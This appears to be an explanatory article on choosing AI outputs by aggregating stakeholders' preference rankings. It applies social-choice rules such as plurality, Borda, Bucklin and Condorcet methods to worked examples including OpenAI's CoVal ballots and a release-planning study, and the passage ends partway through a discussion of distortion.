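# Choosing AI outputs by stakeholders' preference rankings

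## What does it mean to choose an AI output from stakeholders' rankings?

An AI system can easily produce several answers to one question or several plans for one task. One way to choose among them is to have the stakeholders, the people the output affects, rank them by preference. A fixed rule then turns the rankings into a single choice. The idea has no founding paper and no agreed name. Its rules come from social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions, and most of the work applying them to AI dates from 2024 to 2026.

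Suppose a school asks an AI system to draft a rule about phones. The system returns three drafts, which are the candidate outputs: X bans phones from the building, Y has pupils put them away during lessons, and Z changes nothing. A teacher, a parent and a pupil rank the drafts. They are the stakeholders, meaning the people or groups whose preferences count in the choice. The teacher and the parent both rank X first, Y second and Z third. The pupil ranks Z first, Y second and X third. Each ranking is a ballot, and the three ballots together are the profile. The preferences are ordinal, so the pupil's ballot shows that the pupil prefers Y to X, but not by how much.

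Counting how many stakeholders place each draft at each rank gives the rank counts.

| Draft | First places | Second places | Third places |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (ban) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Y (away in lessons) | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Z (no change) | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Choosing an output from the table requires a rule. Under the plurality rule, which picks the candidate with the most first places, the school adopts X. Under a rule that picks the candidate with the fewest last places, it adopts Y, which nobody ranked first. Some rules need only a table like this one. Others compare the candidates two at a time and need the full ballots, because the table does not show which of two candidates each person preferred.

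### A real ballot

OpenAI has collected ballots of this kind from the public. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), the company recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All of them could read English. Each person saw between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where values matter, with four responses to each prompt. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, describe the resulting data set, which carries the same name. The prompts are synthetic, and so is the disagreement among the responses: a language model first listed different views of the ideal answer and then wrote responses to match, from which the researchers drew four at random. (The company's earlier account has three responses of that kind and a fourth from its model GPT-4o.)

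A participant starts by flagging any of the four responses that seem unacceptable, which may be none or all of them. The participant then ranks the responses twice, first by their own values and preferences and then by what would be best for the world overall. Participants are asked for written reasons at each step. They also rate and write criteria for a good answer. The median time to do all of this for one prompt was about 22 minutes. The published file holds 18,384 assessments of 1,078 prompts, or about 17 per prompt.

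One of the prompts asks whether people should stop eating beef. Response A weighs health, environment, ethics and culture and leaves the decision to the reader. B insists on individual freedom, C defends beef as cultural heritage, and D tells people to stop because cows suffer. Fourteen participants assessed these responses, and four of their ballots look like this, with an equals sign for a tie:

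| Flagged as unacceptable | Personal ranking | Ranking for the world |
|---|---|---|
| C, D | A > B > C = D | A > B > C = D |
| none | B > A > C > D | A = B > C > D |
| D | C > B > A > D | A > D > B > C |
| A, B, C, D | B > C = D > A | B > C = A > D |

The third participant ranked C first for themselves and last for the world. They also ranked D second for the world, although they had just flagged it as unacceptable. The fourth participant rejected every response but still ranked them all. So the flag in CoVal is a separate judgement about each response, not a cutoff in the ranking below which everything is rejected. Anyone counting these ballots has to decide how to combine the flags with the rankings.

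The choice between the two rankings also matters. Six of the fourteen participants gave a different order for the world than for themselves, mostly by adding or dropping a tie. A wins on both sets of ballots here. On the personal ballots, it has seven outright first places against five for B and one for C, with one ballot tying A and B at the top. The two rankings could easily produce different winners on a question that pits private convenience against public harm, and an organiser can't use a counting rule to decide which ranking to ask for.

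OpenAI used the ballots to check its Model Spec, the document on how its models should behave, rather than to pick answers for users. It compared the ballots with the rankings of a reasoning model it had instructed to apply the document, and found agreement of about 80% on average. Staff and models turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the document, and internal reviewers adopted some and set others aside. OpenAI lists several limits of the exercise, including a small sample, selection bias from requiring English and from its other entry criteria, and prompts that the company chose.

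### From voting theory to AI

Developers usually train chatbots by asking people which of two answers is better and fitting a reward model to these comparisons. The reward model gives any output a score, which guides further training. If people disagree, the fitting merges their views by a method that nobody chose for its fairness. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should make this step explicit and ask, as voting theorists do, who votes, in what format, and by which rule. The choice of rule can change the winner. In one of their examples, 23 voters rank three alternatives, and three well-known voting methods produce three different winners from the same ballots.

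Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, treat the AI system itself as a voting rule, written f(X, P1, …, Pn) = Y. X is the input, such as a student's question about where to study; P1 to Pn are the stated preferences of n stakeholders, such as parents' associations and universities; and Y is the output. When X is fixed, f takes in preferences and returns one of the possible outcomes, as a voting rule does. Stakeholders don't have to submit rankings, as long as the system can work out from each one's stated preferences which of two outputs that stakeholder would rather have. The company that controls the system is not one of the stakeholders, because it decides what f looks like.

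Treating an AI system as choosing an output from stakeholders' rankings makes it testable by the standards of voting theory. One can ask whether a stakeholder ever does worse by stating a preference than by staying silent, or whether the system returns an output when everyone prefers another that was available. Because AI systems are complex and partly random, Bachmann and colleagues suggest counting violations instead of requiring that there be none. A practical check is to run the system with and without the stakeholders' input and see whether they prefer the output produced without it. Many current systems can't be tested this way because they take no such input. Bachmann and colleagues liken this to a more extreme form of dictatorship.

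### Where in the process the ballots count

Stakeholders' rankings can be used to choose between finished answers. The system writes several candidates, stakeholders rank them, and the user sees the winner. Conitzer and colleagues sketch a version with simulated voters, in which a model predicts how a representative sample of stakeholders would rate many candidate responses to each prompt, and a voting rule selects one. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) reports similar experiments, in which a jury of personalised reward models votes on the candidates. Bachmann and colleagues consider elaborate collective decisions at the moment of use typically infeasible, and would have people agree beforehand on principles for the system to apply. They are surely right about a chatbot that relies on human voters, because its user will not wait for a poll. Simulating the voters reduces the delay, but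 the main concern is then whether the simulation is accurate.

The candidates can also be plans that the system has not yet carried out. In *Lark* (2025), stakeholders rank candidate strategies, and a weighted Borda count picks one. Strategies earn points by rank, with equal steps between ranks, and some stakeholders' points count for more than others'. Voting on plans works the same way as voting on answers, but it happens before the system acts, and real people may have hours or days to read the options.

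The third place is training, where Conitzer and colleagues propose that a jury, rather than a single evaluator, rank the responses to each prompt. A voting rule merges the jurors' rankings into one collective ranking, and the reward model learns from that. The votes shape the model's general tendencies, which carry over to questions no juror saw, rather than picking a particular answer for a particular user. Training therefore has by far the widest reach of the three, but it is also the hardest to check, because a juror cannot trace a later answer back to the votes.

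Nearly all of this is still at the stage of proposals and experiments. The closest thing to public use is Habermolt, a small research website where AI agents deliberate for their users, described in *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026). Each agent interviews its user, writes an opinion, and ranks candidate statements that the agents have drafted. The Schulze method, a rule based on one-to-one comparisons, then picks a consensus statement. The rankings come from the AI agents, but users can correct their agent's ranking at any time, which triggers a recount. By May 2026 the site had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents.

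### Why ranks and not scores

The teacher, the parent and the pupil could instead have given each draft a mark out of ten. Marks carry more information than ranks, but adding them up assumes that one point from the teacher is worth one point from the pupil. If the teacher gives the ban an 8 and the pupil gives it a 4, the marks alone don't justify that assumption, since the teacher may mark everything generously. *Lark* uses ranked ballots to avoid comparing the strength of different people's preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains why this comparison is hard. It always needs a moral argument that can't be derived from the numbers, even when the answer is plain, as when one person's slight inconvenience is weighed against another's severe illness.

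Using rankings does not entirely avoid the problem of comparing people. Counting first places gives the same weight to a voter who barely cares as to one who cares a great deal. This is still a comparison, though a simpler one that everyone can see.

Another worry about scores is that evaluators can exaggerate them. Conitzer and colleagues imagine an evaluator who thinks a response deserves a 3 and expects two others to give it a 6. Reporting 3 honestly would make the average 5, but reporting 0 would lower it to 4, closer to what the evaluator wants. This is a problem with averaging more than with scores themselves, because the median would be 6 either way. Ranked ballots can also be manipulated. Voting theorists proved in the 1970s that every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting their preferences, which is hard to reconcile with the claim in *Lark* that its Borda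 count resists manipulation.

The main drawback of rankings is that they omit how strongly people prefer one option to another. Suppose the teacher and the parent find X and Y almost equally good, while the pupil needs a phone at hand to monitor a medical condition. The ballots are the same as in the first table, and the ban still has the most first places. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves a related point about training. Suppose two models differ on only two prompts, and each gives the better answer to one of them. People's comparisons of the answers to each prompt are the same whichever prompt matters more to them. A method that uses only these comparisons must therefore return the same model in both cases, and in one of them that model is the wrong one.

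How much this matters depends on the task. Choosing among four answers to one question involves no trade-off between prompts, so the proof does not directly apply, and rankings seem a sensible default when the stakes are similar for everyone. But when one stakeholder could lose far more than the others, a ranking alone is not enough, and the ballot also needs a way to record serious objections. CoVal's flag for unacceptable responses is a rough attempt at this.

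### Are preferences the right raw material?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise a deeper objection to both ranks and scores. They argue that AI systems should not aim at preferences, however one collects or combines them. People build their preferences out of values, norms and reasons, and the preferences shift with context, adapt to bad circumstances and can reflect prejudice. Combining them can therefore give a clear result without showing what a system should do. For example, most users may say they would enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, but that does not settle whether it should. Similarly, if most annotators do not notice a certain kind of demeaning remark, the majority will approve it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that stakeholders negotiate standards suited to each system's role, such as those of a good assistant, and that developers align the system with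 those standards.

This is a strong case against treating a vote as the final word on what an AI system ought to do, but a weaker one against using ballots as a tool, which the paper itself allows. It accepts preferences as evidence about people's values, and it separates the rule that combines them, which is part of a procedure, from the standard for judging the result. It also suggests a veto for copyright holders over what the majority would enjoy. On that view, the agreed norms would first rule out some candidates, and the ballots would decide among the rest. If the school's norms guarantee access to medical devices, draft X is either removed before anyone votes or revised to include an exception. Y and Z both remain, and no norm favors either, so a vote is a reasonable way to choose between them.

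How well the reply works depends on the norms, which someone has to write. People who disagree about phones may disagree about the norms too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to agree more easily on principles than on one scale for ranking every outcome. That seems plausible for broad prohibitions, but less so for the contested political questions that make up much of CoVal.

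## How do first, second and lower preferences decide the winner?

Common counting rules differ in how much a second, third or last place counts relative to a first. Twenty real ballots on four computer-made plans show how much the winner depends on the rule used.

Nayebi and Ruhe (2019), in *Asymmetric Release Planning*, used an optimiser, a program that searches for the best combinations within given limits, to plan the next version of a television-streaming app. There were 36 possible features and not enough working hours for all of them. The optimiser returned four plans, each with a different balance between pleasing users with new features and annoying them by leaving others out. Six managers from the company and 14 graduate students, who stood in for customers, ranked the plans twice, once with satisfaction in mind and once with dissatisfaction. The dissatisfaction ballots give these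 rank counts:

| Plan | First places | Second places | Third places | Fourth places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Plan 2 | 4 | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| Plan 3 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Plan 4 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 11 |

The first places add up to 24 because two ballots, which the table includes as printed, contain ties. Nayebi and Ruhe wanted to know whether people agreed on a best plan, and found that they did not. They did not hold a vote. Plans 1 and 2 share 18 of their 19 features.

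### Counting from the top

The number of stakeholders who rank candidate c first is r1(c), the number who rank it second is r2(c), and so on. The plurality rule picks the candidate with the largest r1(c), which here is Plan 1, with 10 first places against 6 for Plan 4. Lower ranks don't count, so it makes no difference that 11 people ranked the runner-up last.

The lexicographic rank rule also starts by comparing first-place counts. If two candidates tie, it compares their second places, then their third, and so on until the counts differ, and the candidate with the larger count at that rank wins. A dictionary orders words the same way, letter by letter. The rule puts the four plans in the order 1, 4, 2, 3. Plans 2 and 3 have four first places each, but Plan 2 ranks higher because it has nine second places to Plan 3's seven. On the satisfaction ballots, Plans 1 and 4 tie for the most first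 places with eight each, so plurality gives no winner. The lexicographic rule picks Plan 1, which has four second places to Plan 4's two.

The Olympic medal table works the same way. Kondratev, Ianovski and Nesterov (2019), in *How should we score athletes and candidates*, recount that Bernie Ecclestone, the former head of Formula One, wanted to choose its champions by medals too, because he disliked the idea of a champion who had never won a race. In 1999, Emilio Alzamora took motorcycling's 125cc title by 227 points to 226 without winning any of the 16 races, while his rivals Melandri and Azuma won five each. If each race is a ballot and the riders are the candidates, the lexicographic rule puts Melandri ahead of Azuma and Alzamora, because Melandri also had two second places and Azuma had none.

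Lower preferences matter more often when there are fewer ballots. A panel of five will often tie on first places. With thousands of stakeholders, exact ties are rare, so the lexicographic rule will nearly always give the same winner as plurality.

### Points for every rank

A positional scoring rule fixes a number of points for each rank, s1 for a first place down to sm for the last of m places. The candidate with the highest total wins:

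S(c) = s1·r1(c) + s2·r2(c) + … + sm·rm(c)

With four candidates, plurality is the scoring rule with points (1, 0, 0, 0). The Borda rule uses (3, 2, 1, 0), so on a ballot without ties a candidate earns one point for every rival ranked below it. Antiplurality uses (1, 1, 1, 0), so the candidate with the fewest last places wins. *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2005) calls it the veto rule, although a single last place does not rule a candidate out. *The axiomatic characterizations of majority voting and scoring rules* (Merlin, 2003) points out that multiplying all the points by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, never changes the result, so only the relative sizes of the steps between ranks matter.

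| Plan | Plurality | Borda | Average rank | Antiplurality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 10 | 38 | 2.10 | 16 |
| Plan 2 | 4 | 36 | 2.20 | 19 |
| Plan 3 | 4 | 32 | 2.40 | 17 |
| Plan 4 | 6 | 21 | 2.95 | 9 |

The Borda and average-rank columns always give the same order. A candidate at rank j earns m − j points, so its total over n ballots is n·m minus the sum of its ranks, and the candidate with the highest total has the lowest average rank. Plan 1 wins by two points, a margin so small that the result depends on how one counts the two tied ballots. Plan 2 wins under antiplurality because only one person put it last.

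The table also shows what it would take for other points to change the winner. Plan 3 has as many first and third places as Plan 2 but fewer second places and more last ones, so it can't overtake Plan 2 as long as a higher rank never earns fewer points than a lower one. Plan 4 has fewer places than Plan 1 at each of the top three ranks and can't overtake it either. That leaves Plans 1 and 2. If a first place earns 1 point and a last place 0, Plan 1's lead over Plan 2 is

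6 − 7·s2 − 2·s3

and Plan 1 wins when 7·s2 + 2·s3 is less than 6. On this scale Borda gives two thirds of a point for second place and one third for third, which makes 5⅓. Keep third place at one third, and Plan 2 wins once a second place is worth more than about 0.76 of a first. An organiser would find it hard to defend 0.67 over 0.77 on principle, so with ballots like these it is fairer to call the result close than to treat the Borda winner as the group's clear choice.

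### How many second places make up for a first?

Under Borda with four candidates, three second places are worth as much as two firsts. Under the lexicographic rule no number of second places makes up for one first place. It is still a scoring rule for any fixed number of stakeholders, with points that fall by a factor of n + 1 at each rank:

sj = (n + 1)^(m − j)

With 20 stakeholders and four plans, a first place earns 9,261 points, a second 441, a third 21 and a fourth 1. A plan that all 20 stakeholders rank second earns 8,820 points, less than a single first place earns.

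The same argument works at every rank. Suppose a and b have equal counts at each rank through k − 1, and a has at least one more place than b at rank k. Then a leads by at least (n + 1)^(m − k) points after rank k. Candidate b can catch up only at lower ranks, where it has at most n places, each worth at most (n + 1)^(m − k − 1) points, and these add up to less than a's lead.

Each plan's rank counts also form the digits of a number. With 20 stakeholders, no count exceeds 20, so each count is one digit in base 21, and comparing two such numbers means comparing their digits from the left. Plan 1 scores 93,580, Plan 4 55,640, Plan 2 41,140 and Plan 3 40,260, which is the lexicographic order found above.

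Borda and the lexicographic rule belong to one family, which Kondratev and colleagues derive from two requirements. The first is that a candidate everyone ranks last should finish last, and removing it should not change the order of the others. The second is that a candidate everyone ranks first should finish first, and removing it should not change the order of the others either. These requirements are modest for AI-generated candidates, since a system can easily produce one answer that everybody finds worst, and that answer should not affect the choice among the rest.

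Together, the two requirements almost determine how many points each rank earns. Suppose last place earns 0, the next place up earns 1 and the one above that earns 1 + p. Removing a unanimous winner moves every other candidate up a rank, and removing a unanimous loser leaves the others' ranks unchanged. For the order to survive both removals, the steps between points must keep the same proportions all the way up the scale. The first two steps are 1 and p, so the third must be p², which makes the next value 1 + p + p². Each step is therefore p times the step below it.

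When p = 1, all steps are equal and the rule is the Borda count. As p grows, the rule approaches the lexicographic rule, and the points for 20 stakeholders are the case p = 21. As p shrinks towards zero, the rule approaches choosing the option with the fewest last places and breaking ties by counting upwards from the bottom. On the release-planning ballots, Plan 1 wins when p is above roughly 0.8 and Plan 2 wins when it is below. Plan 2 is therefore the choice only if the organiser cares more about sparing stakeholders their last choice than about giving them their first.

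### Bucklin

The Bucklin rule counts first places, then first and second places together, and so on, until some candidate has the support of more than half the stakeholders. Conitzer and Sandholm write B(c, l) for the number of voters who rank c among their top l candidates. A candidate's score is the smallest l for which B(c, l) is greater than n/2, where n is the number of voters, and the lowest score wins. If several candidates first reach a majority at the same l, the one with the highest B(c, l) wins.

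With 20 stakeholders, a majority is 11. Plan 1 has 10 first places, so no plan wins in the first round. When second places are added, Plan 1 has 12, Plan 2 has 13 and Plan 3 has 11. All three now have a majority, and Plan 2 wins because it has the most support. If the threshold were at least half instead of more than half, Plan 1 would have won in the first round. Organisers who use Bucklin should therefore settle the wording of the threshold before they see the ballots, especially for a small panel with an even number of members.

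Twelve stakeholders prefer Plan 1 to Plan 2, seven prefer Plan 2, and one ranks them equal. Plan 2 still wins under Bucklin because second places count as much as first places in the second round. Eight of the twelve rank Plan 1 first and Plan 2 second, so their ballots count equally for both in that round. One-to-one comparisons can also be inconclusive. Plans 1 and 3 tie at nine each, and other ballots can produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

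### What counts as a good compromise

The six managers' ballots contain no ties, and they pull the rules further apart.

| Plan | First places | Second places | Third places | Fourth places | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Plan 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Plan 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Plan 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 9 |

Plurality and the lexicographic rule choose Plan 4. Both maximise the number of people who get their first choice, regardless of how everyone else ranks the result. Here, half the managers get their favourite plan and the other half get their least favourite. That can be reasonable when a second choice is hardly better than a last one, but it is harder to defend for a public rule or a shared plan that everyone has to follow.

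Bucklin chooses Plan 3, which four of the six managers put in their top two. It finds the highest level of satisfaction that a majority can reach. But people outside the majority can do very badly, and the manager who put Plan 3 last has no more influence on the result than one who put it third.

Antiplurality chooses Plan 2, because no manager put it last. The rule is meant to spare people the worst outcome, but it treats a third place the same as a first, so a candidate that excites nobody can easily win. Under Borda, Plans 2 and 3 tie at 10 points. Borda gives every one-place move the same weight, so raising a candidate from fourth to third in one person's ranking offsets lowering it from first to second in another's. Plan 1 wins under Borda and plurality among all 20, but under none of these rules among the managers.

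Kondratev and colleagues prove that no rule in their family, including its limiting cases, can guarantee both that a majority's favourite wins and that a majority's least favourite loses. The lexicographic rule is the only one that always elects a candidate with more than half the first places, but it can also elect a candidate that more than half the voters put last. Only the rules from Borda downwards, with p of at most 1, never do so. For choosing an AI output on behalf of a group, guaranteeing that a majority's least favourite loses seems more valuable. Kondratev and colleagues similarly argue that a group of friends will not last long if a recommendation system suggests films that most of them detest.

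Conitzer and Sandholm treat each ballot as an imperfect guess at which candidate is really the best, whereas everything above treats it as a statement of what the voter wants. They show that every scoring rule picks the candidate most likely to be best if voters make errors in a particular way. The chance of a voter placing the best candidate at rank j must be proportional to 2 to the power sj, where sj is the score the rule gives to rank j. For Borda with four candidates, the chances for ranks one to four are in the ratio 8:4:2:1. For plurality the ratio is 2:1:1:1, so a second place is no stronger evidence for a candidate than a last place.

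The lexicographic rule looks odd in this light. If its points for 20 stakeholders are rescaled so that the best candidate is twice as likely to come first as second, that candidate is only about 3% more likely to come second than third. For the rule to make sense, stakeholders would have to be fairly good at spotting the best answer but otherwise almost unable to tell a good answer from a bad one. This is a reason to prefer something closer to Borda when an answer can be right or wrong, as with code or medical facts. It matters little for the school's phone rule, where there may be no correct draft.

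### When each person gets a different item

The lexicographic idea also appears in allocating jobs, rooms and other goods that only one person can have. *Rank-Maximal Matchings*, by Irving, Kavitha and colleagues, studies applicants who rank posts. A matching gives each applicant at most one post and each post to at most one applicant. It is rank-maximal if as many applicants as possible get their first choice and, subject to that, as many as possible get their second, and so on. *AUPCR Maximizing Matchings* (2017) describes a matching by its signature, a list of how many applicants received their first choice, their second and so on, ending with how many received nothing. One compares signatures from the left, as with rank counts.

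Take four of the 20 people in the release-planning study, and suppose each could have a plan of their own, with no plan going to two people. Their ballots are:

- Student 2: 1 > 2 > 3 > 4
- Student 5: 4 > 3 > 2 > 1
- Student 13: 2 > 3 > 1 > 4
- Manager 1: 3 > 1 > 2 > 4

The four people all have different favourites, so if each can have a separate plan, everyone gets their first choice and the signature is (4, 0, 0, 0). If they have to share one plan, each plan has exactly one first place, so the lexicographic rule turns to lower preferences. Plan 3 wins with two second places and one third, and three of the four people don't get their favourite.

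So if twenty people all want Plan 1, their agreement makes it harder to hand out single copies but easier to choose a shared plan. An AI system that can answer each user separately avoids both problems, since it can give any answer to as many people as want it. The counting rules are needed when one output has to serve everybody.

Choosing a shared output also takes less computation than finding a rank-maximal matching, because it only requires comparing one list of counts per candidate. There are 24 ways to assign four plans to four people, and the number grows rapidly with more people and items, so finding a rank-maximal matching requires a specialised algorithm, which Irving and colleagues provide.

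The points needed to give higher ranks priority also differ between matchings and votes on a common output, so results about rank-maximal matchings do not simply carry over. In a matching, giving one person a better item disturbs at most two existing pairings, that person's old one and the item's old one, so it is enough for points to fall by more than half from each rank to the next. Switching a shared output changes what all n stakeholders receive, so the factor between ranks has to grow with n.

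### Which requirements lead to points

In 1975, the economist H. Peyton Young published four requirements that a rule for choosing winners must meet to be a scoring rule.

Anonymity means a ballot counts the same whoever cast it. The *Lark* system is not anonymous because it weights some stakeholders' points more heavily. Neutrality means the rule treats all candidates alike, so the status quo, in Merlin's example, has no special role. A rule that keeps an AI system's default answer unless two thirds prefer another is not neutral.

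Reinforcement applies when two groups vote separately and then pool their ballots. If any candidates win in both groups, those candidates and no others must win the pooled vote. Scoring rules meet this requirement because points add up, so a candidate with the highest total in each group also has the highest total overall.

Continuity requires that if one group has a single winner, enough copies of that group can outvote any other fixed group.

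*Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (2024) restates Young's theorem that, when there is no upper limit on the number of possible voters, a rule meets all four requirements if and only if it is a scoring rule. *Voting with Partial Orders* (2024) proves a similar result for ballots that leave some candidates uncompared, which is useful when stakeholders can't rank every output.

The release-planning ballots show that Bucklin fails reinforcement. They can be split into a group of five (Students 2, 3, 4 and 5 and Manager 1) and a group of the other 15 people. In the group of five, no plan has a majority of first places, but Plan 1 leads with four supporters once second places are added. In the group of 15, Plan 1 has an immediate majority with eight first places. Bucklin therefore chooses Plan 1 in each group, but it chooses Plan 2 when all 20 ballots are counted together.

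This kind of reversal can happen even without tied ballots. Conitzer and Sandholm give an example with five candidates and seven strict rankings, in which a group of three and a group of four both elect a, but the seven together elect b. So no assumption about independent errors of the kind described above can justify Bucklin as a way of finding the best candidate. The reversal is also a practical problem for anyone who polls people country by country, since an answer could win in every country and still lose the combined count.

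The lexicographic rule satisfies reinforcement but fails continuity. On the satisfaction ballots it chooses Plan 1, which ties with Plan 4 on first places and leads on second places. If those 20 ballots are copied a thousand times and one more person puts Plan 4 first, Plan 4 wins by 8,001 first places to 8,000, even though Plan 1 leads by about 2,000 second places. The one extra first place would still decide the winner however many copies were made. Under Borda, Plan 1 would be about 3,000 points ahead, and the extra ballot would not change the result.

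This explains why the points had to depend on n. For any number of stakeholders, some set of points reproduces the lexicographic rule, but no single set does so for every number. Young showed that dropping continuity gives the composite scoring rules, which include the lexicographic rule and break ties under one set of points by using another. Losing continuity seems to matter little for a panel of 20. The more serious objection is that, as with the managers' ballots, the rule can fully satisfy half the group to the detriment of the other half.

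Young's four requirements do not fix how many points each rank earns, but further conditions narrow the choice. When ballots name only a favourite, plurality is the only rule that satisfies anonymity, neutrality and reinforcement and also picks the voter's favourite when there is only one voter, according to a theorem by Sekiguchi quoted in *A generalization to networks of Young's characterization of the Borda rule* (2022).

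In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, Maskin considers full rankings and starts from the economist Kenneth Arrow's requirement that the group's order of two candidates depend only on how each voter orders those two. He objects that this stops a rule from responding to how strongly people prefer one candidate to the other. He relaxes the requirement just enough to allow for intensity and shows that Borda is the only rule that satisfies both the relaxed version and a set of conditions that nearly all familiar rules meet. However, a ranking indicates intensity only indirectly, through the number of other candidates a voter places between the two. How well that number reflects intensity depends on which candidates are on the ballot.

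Kondratev and colleagues also arrive at Borda, but they add the requirement that a sole winner should not win again when every voter's ranking is reversed. Borda is the only scoring rule that meets this requirement together with either of their two conditions on unanimous winners and losers. Plurality fails the requirement on the managers' ballots, where Plan 4 has three first places and three last places. It wins on the original ballots and again when all six are reversed.

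## When does counting ranks choose badly?

Borda does well on the requirements above, but it can still reject a candidate that a majority prefers to every rival. It also doesn't account for how much people stand to lose, and its winner can change when someone adds a copy of a candidate or misreports their preferences.

### When a majority prefers another candidate

Suppose seven people rank the school's three drafts, where X bans phones, Y has pupils put them away during lessons and Z changes nothing.

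| Number of people | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 3 | X > Y > Z |
| 2 | Y > Z > X |
| 1 | Y > X > Z |
| 1 | Z > X > Y |

Four of the seven prefer X to Y, and four prefer X to Z. X is therefore the Condorcet winner, the candidate that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote. But X and Y have three first places each, and Y has three second places to X's two. Y wins under Borda by 9 points to 8, and also wins under the lexicographic rule, Bucklin and antiplurality. X and Y tie under plurality. A scoring rule can make X the sole winner only if it gives more points for third place than for second.

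Young's theorem implies that any rule that always elects the Condorcet winner must break at least one of his four requirements, usually reinforcement, which Bucklin also breaks.

The school could defend Y as the better compromise here, because X wins each comparison by a single vote and two people put X last. That defence is weaker when most people rank one candidate first. If three people rank X > Y > Z and two rank Y > Z > X, Borda elects Y by 7 points to 6. Y wins only because the two people who prefer Y put Z between Y and X. Without Z on the list, X wins by three votes to two.

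Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1951 shows that a rule can exclude this kind of dependence only at a much higher price. It covers rules that turn the rankings of a finite group of voters over at least three candidates into one group ranking. Arrow set four conditions:

- The rule gives a result for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- The group ranking is complete and transitive. It orders every pair of candidates, possibly as a tie, and if A is at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, then A is at least as high as C.
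- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranking puts A above B.
- The group's order of A and B depends only on how each voter orders A and B.

Only a dictatorship meets all four conditions. In a dictatorship, whenever one particular voter prefers one candidate to another, the group ranking places the preferred candidate higher, whatever the other voters report. Conitzer and colleagues point out that a similar theorem covers rules that only pick a winner.

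Rank counting fails the last condition, which voting theorists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. Borda and the lexicographic rule meet the other three. Plurality also fails the third, because it ties two candidates that have no first places even if everyone prefers one to the other. Without independence, the choice between two good AI answers can depend on whether the system also generated a particular third answer.

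Comparing candidates two at a time avoids the problem if there is a Condorcet winner, but there may not be one. These are the ballots in the 23-voter example that Conitzer and colleagues use to show three methods disagreeing:

| Number of voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 4 | A > B > C |
| 4 | A > C > B |
| 9 | B > C > A |
| 4 | C > A > B |
| 2 | C > B > A |

A beats B by 12 votes to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. Whichever candidate wins, a majority prefers one of the others. Borda elects C with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Plurality elects B. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, elects A.

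Condorcet methods elect the Condorcet winner if there is one and differ in whom they elect if there isn't. *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information* (Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, 2024) compares several. Black's method falls back on Borda, so it would elect C here. Minimax elects the candidate whose worst defeat has the smallest margin. A's worst defeat is by seven votes, C's by three and B's by one, so Minimax elects B.

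Borda and Minimax both need the full ballots, so an organiser who keeps them can find both winners with little extra effort. There is little to dispute if both methods pick the same draft. If they pick different drafts, as they do for the seven people above, the organiser can ask the AI system for more drafts before choosing one, which is rarely possible in an ordinary election.

### Small preferences and large losses

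Borda does no better than plurality for the pupil who needs a phone to monitor a medical condition. The ban beats Y by 4 points to 3, however much the pupil would lose.

Researchers measure this welfare loss as distortion. A rule's distortion is the largest possible ratio of the total welfare from the best candidate to the total welfare from the candidate the rule elects, across all ballots and all welfare numbers that fit them. Without a limit on those numbers, distortion has no upper bound, because the pupil's loss could be any size. Much of the work surveyed in *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) therefore assumes that each person's values for the candidates add up to one.

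In one example, five people prefer candidate A, five prefer candidate B, and the rule elects A. Each person's values for the two candidates add up to 1. A's supporters might value both at about a half, while B's supporters value B at 1 and A at 0. A is then worth about 2.5 in total and B about 7.5, which is three times as much. A majority vote between two candidates can't do worse than this, because at least half the people value the winner at a half or more. The winner therefore has at least a quarter of the total value, and the loser has at most three quarters.

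The guarantee weakens as the number of candidates grows. With m candidates and n people, the plurality winner is the favourite of at least n/m people, each of whom values it at 1/m or more. Its total value is therefore at least n/m², while no candidate's total can exceed n. With four candidates, this argument guarantees only that the winner is worth at least a sixteenth as much as the best candidate. No rule that avoids chance can keep the worst-case ratio between the best candidate's value and the winner's from growing on the order of m². Rules that pick partly at random can reduce that growth to roughly the square root of m.

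Borda has no such guarantee. Suppose three people submit the ballots A > D > B > C, B > D > C > A and C > D > A > B. D wins with 6 points to 4 for each of the others. If all three people care only about their favourite, D is worth nothing to anyone, while each other candidate is worth 1 in total. But the same ballots also fit people who value D almost as much as their favourite, with each worth about a half to them. D is then worth about 1.5 in total and the others about 0.5 each, so D is the right choice. Plurality looks better than Borda if judged by the worst case alone, but that seems a weak reason to prefer it for choosing among four AI answers, where a second choice is usually worth something.

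Under less extreme assumptions, there is also a limit to how badly Borda can choose. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that people compare two candidates at a time and don't always pick the one they value more. The chance that they do rises with the difference in value, and a number β sets how fast it rises. If values run from 0 to 1 and β is 5, a person picks the better candidate about 62% of the time when the difference is 0.1, and about 92% of the time when it is 0.5. Across many people, how often each candidate is picked therefore gives some information about how strongly people feel.

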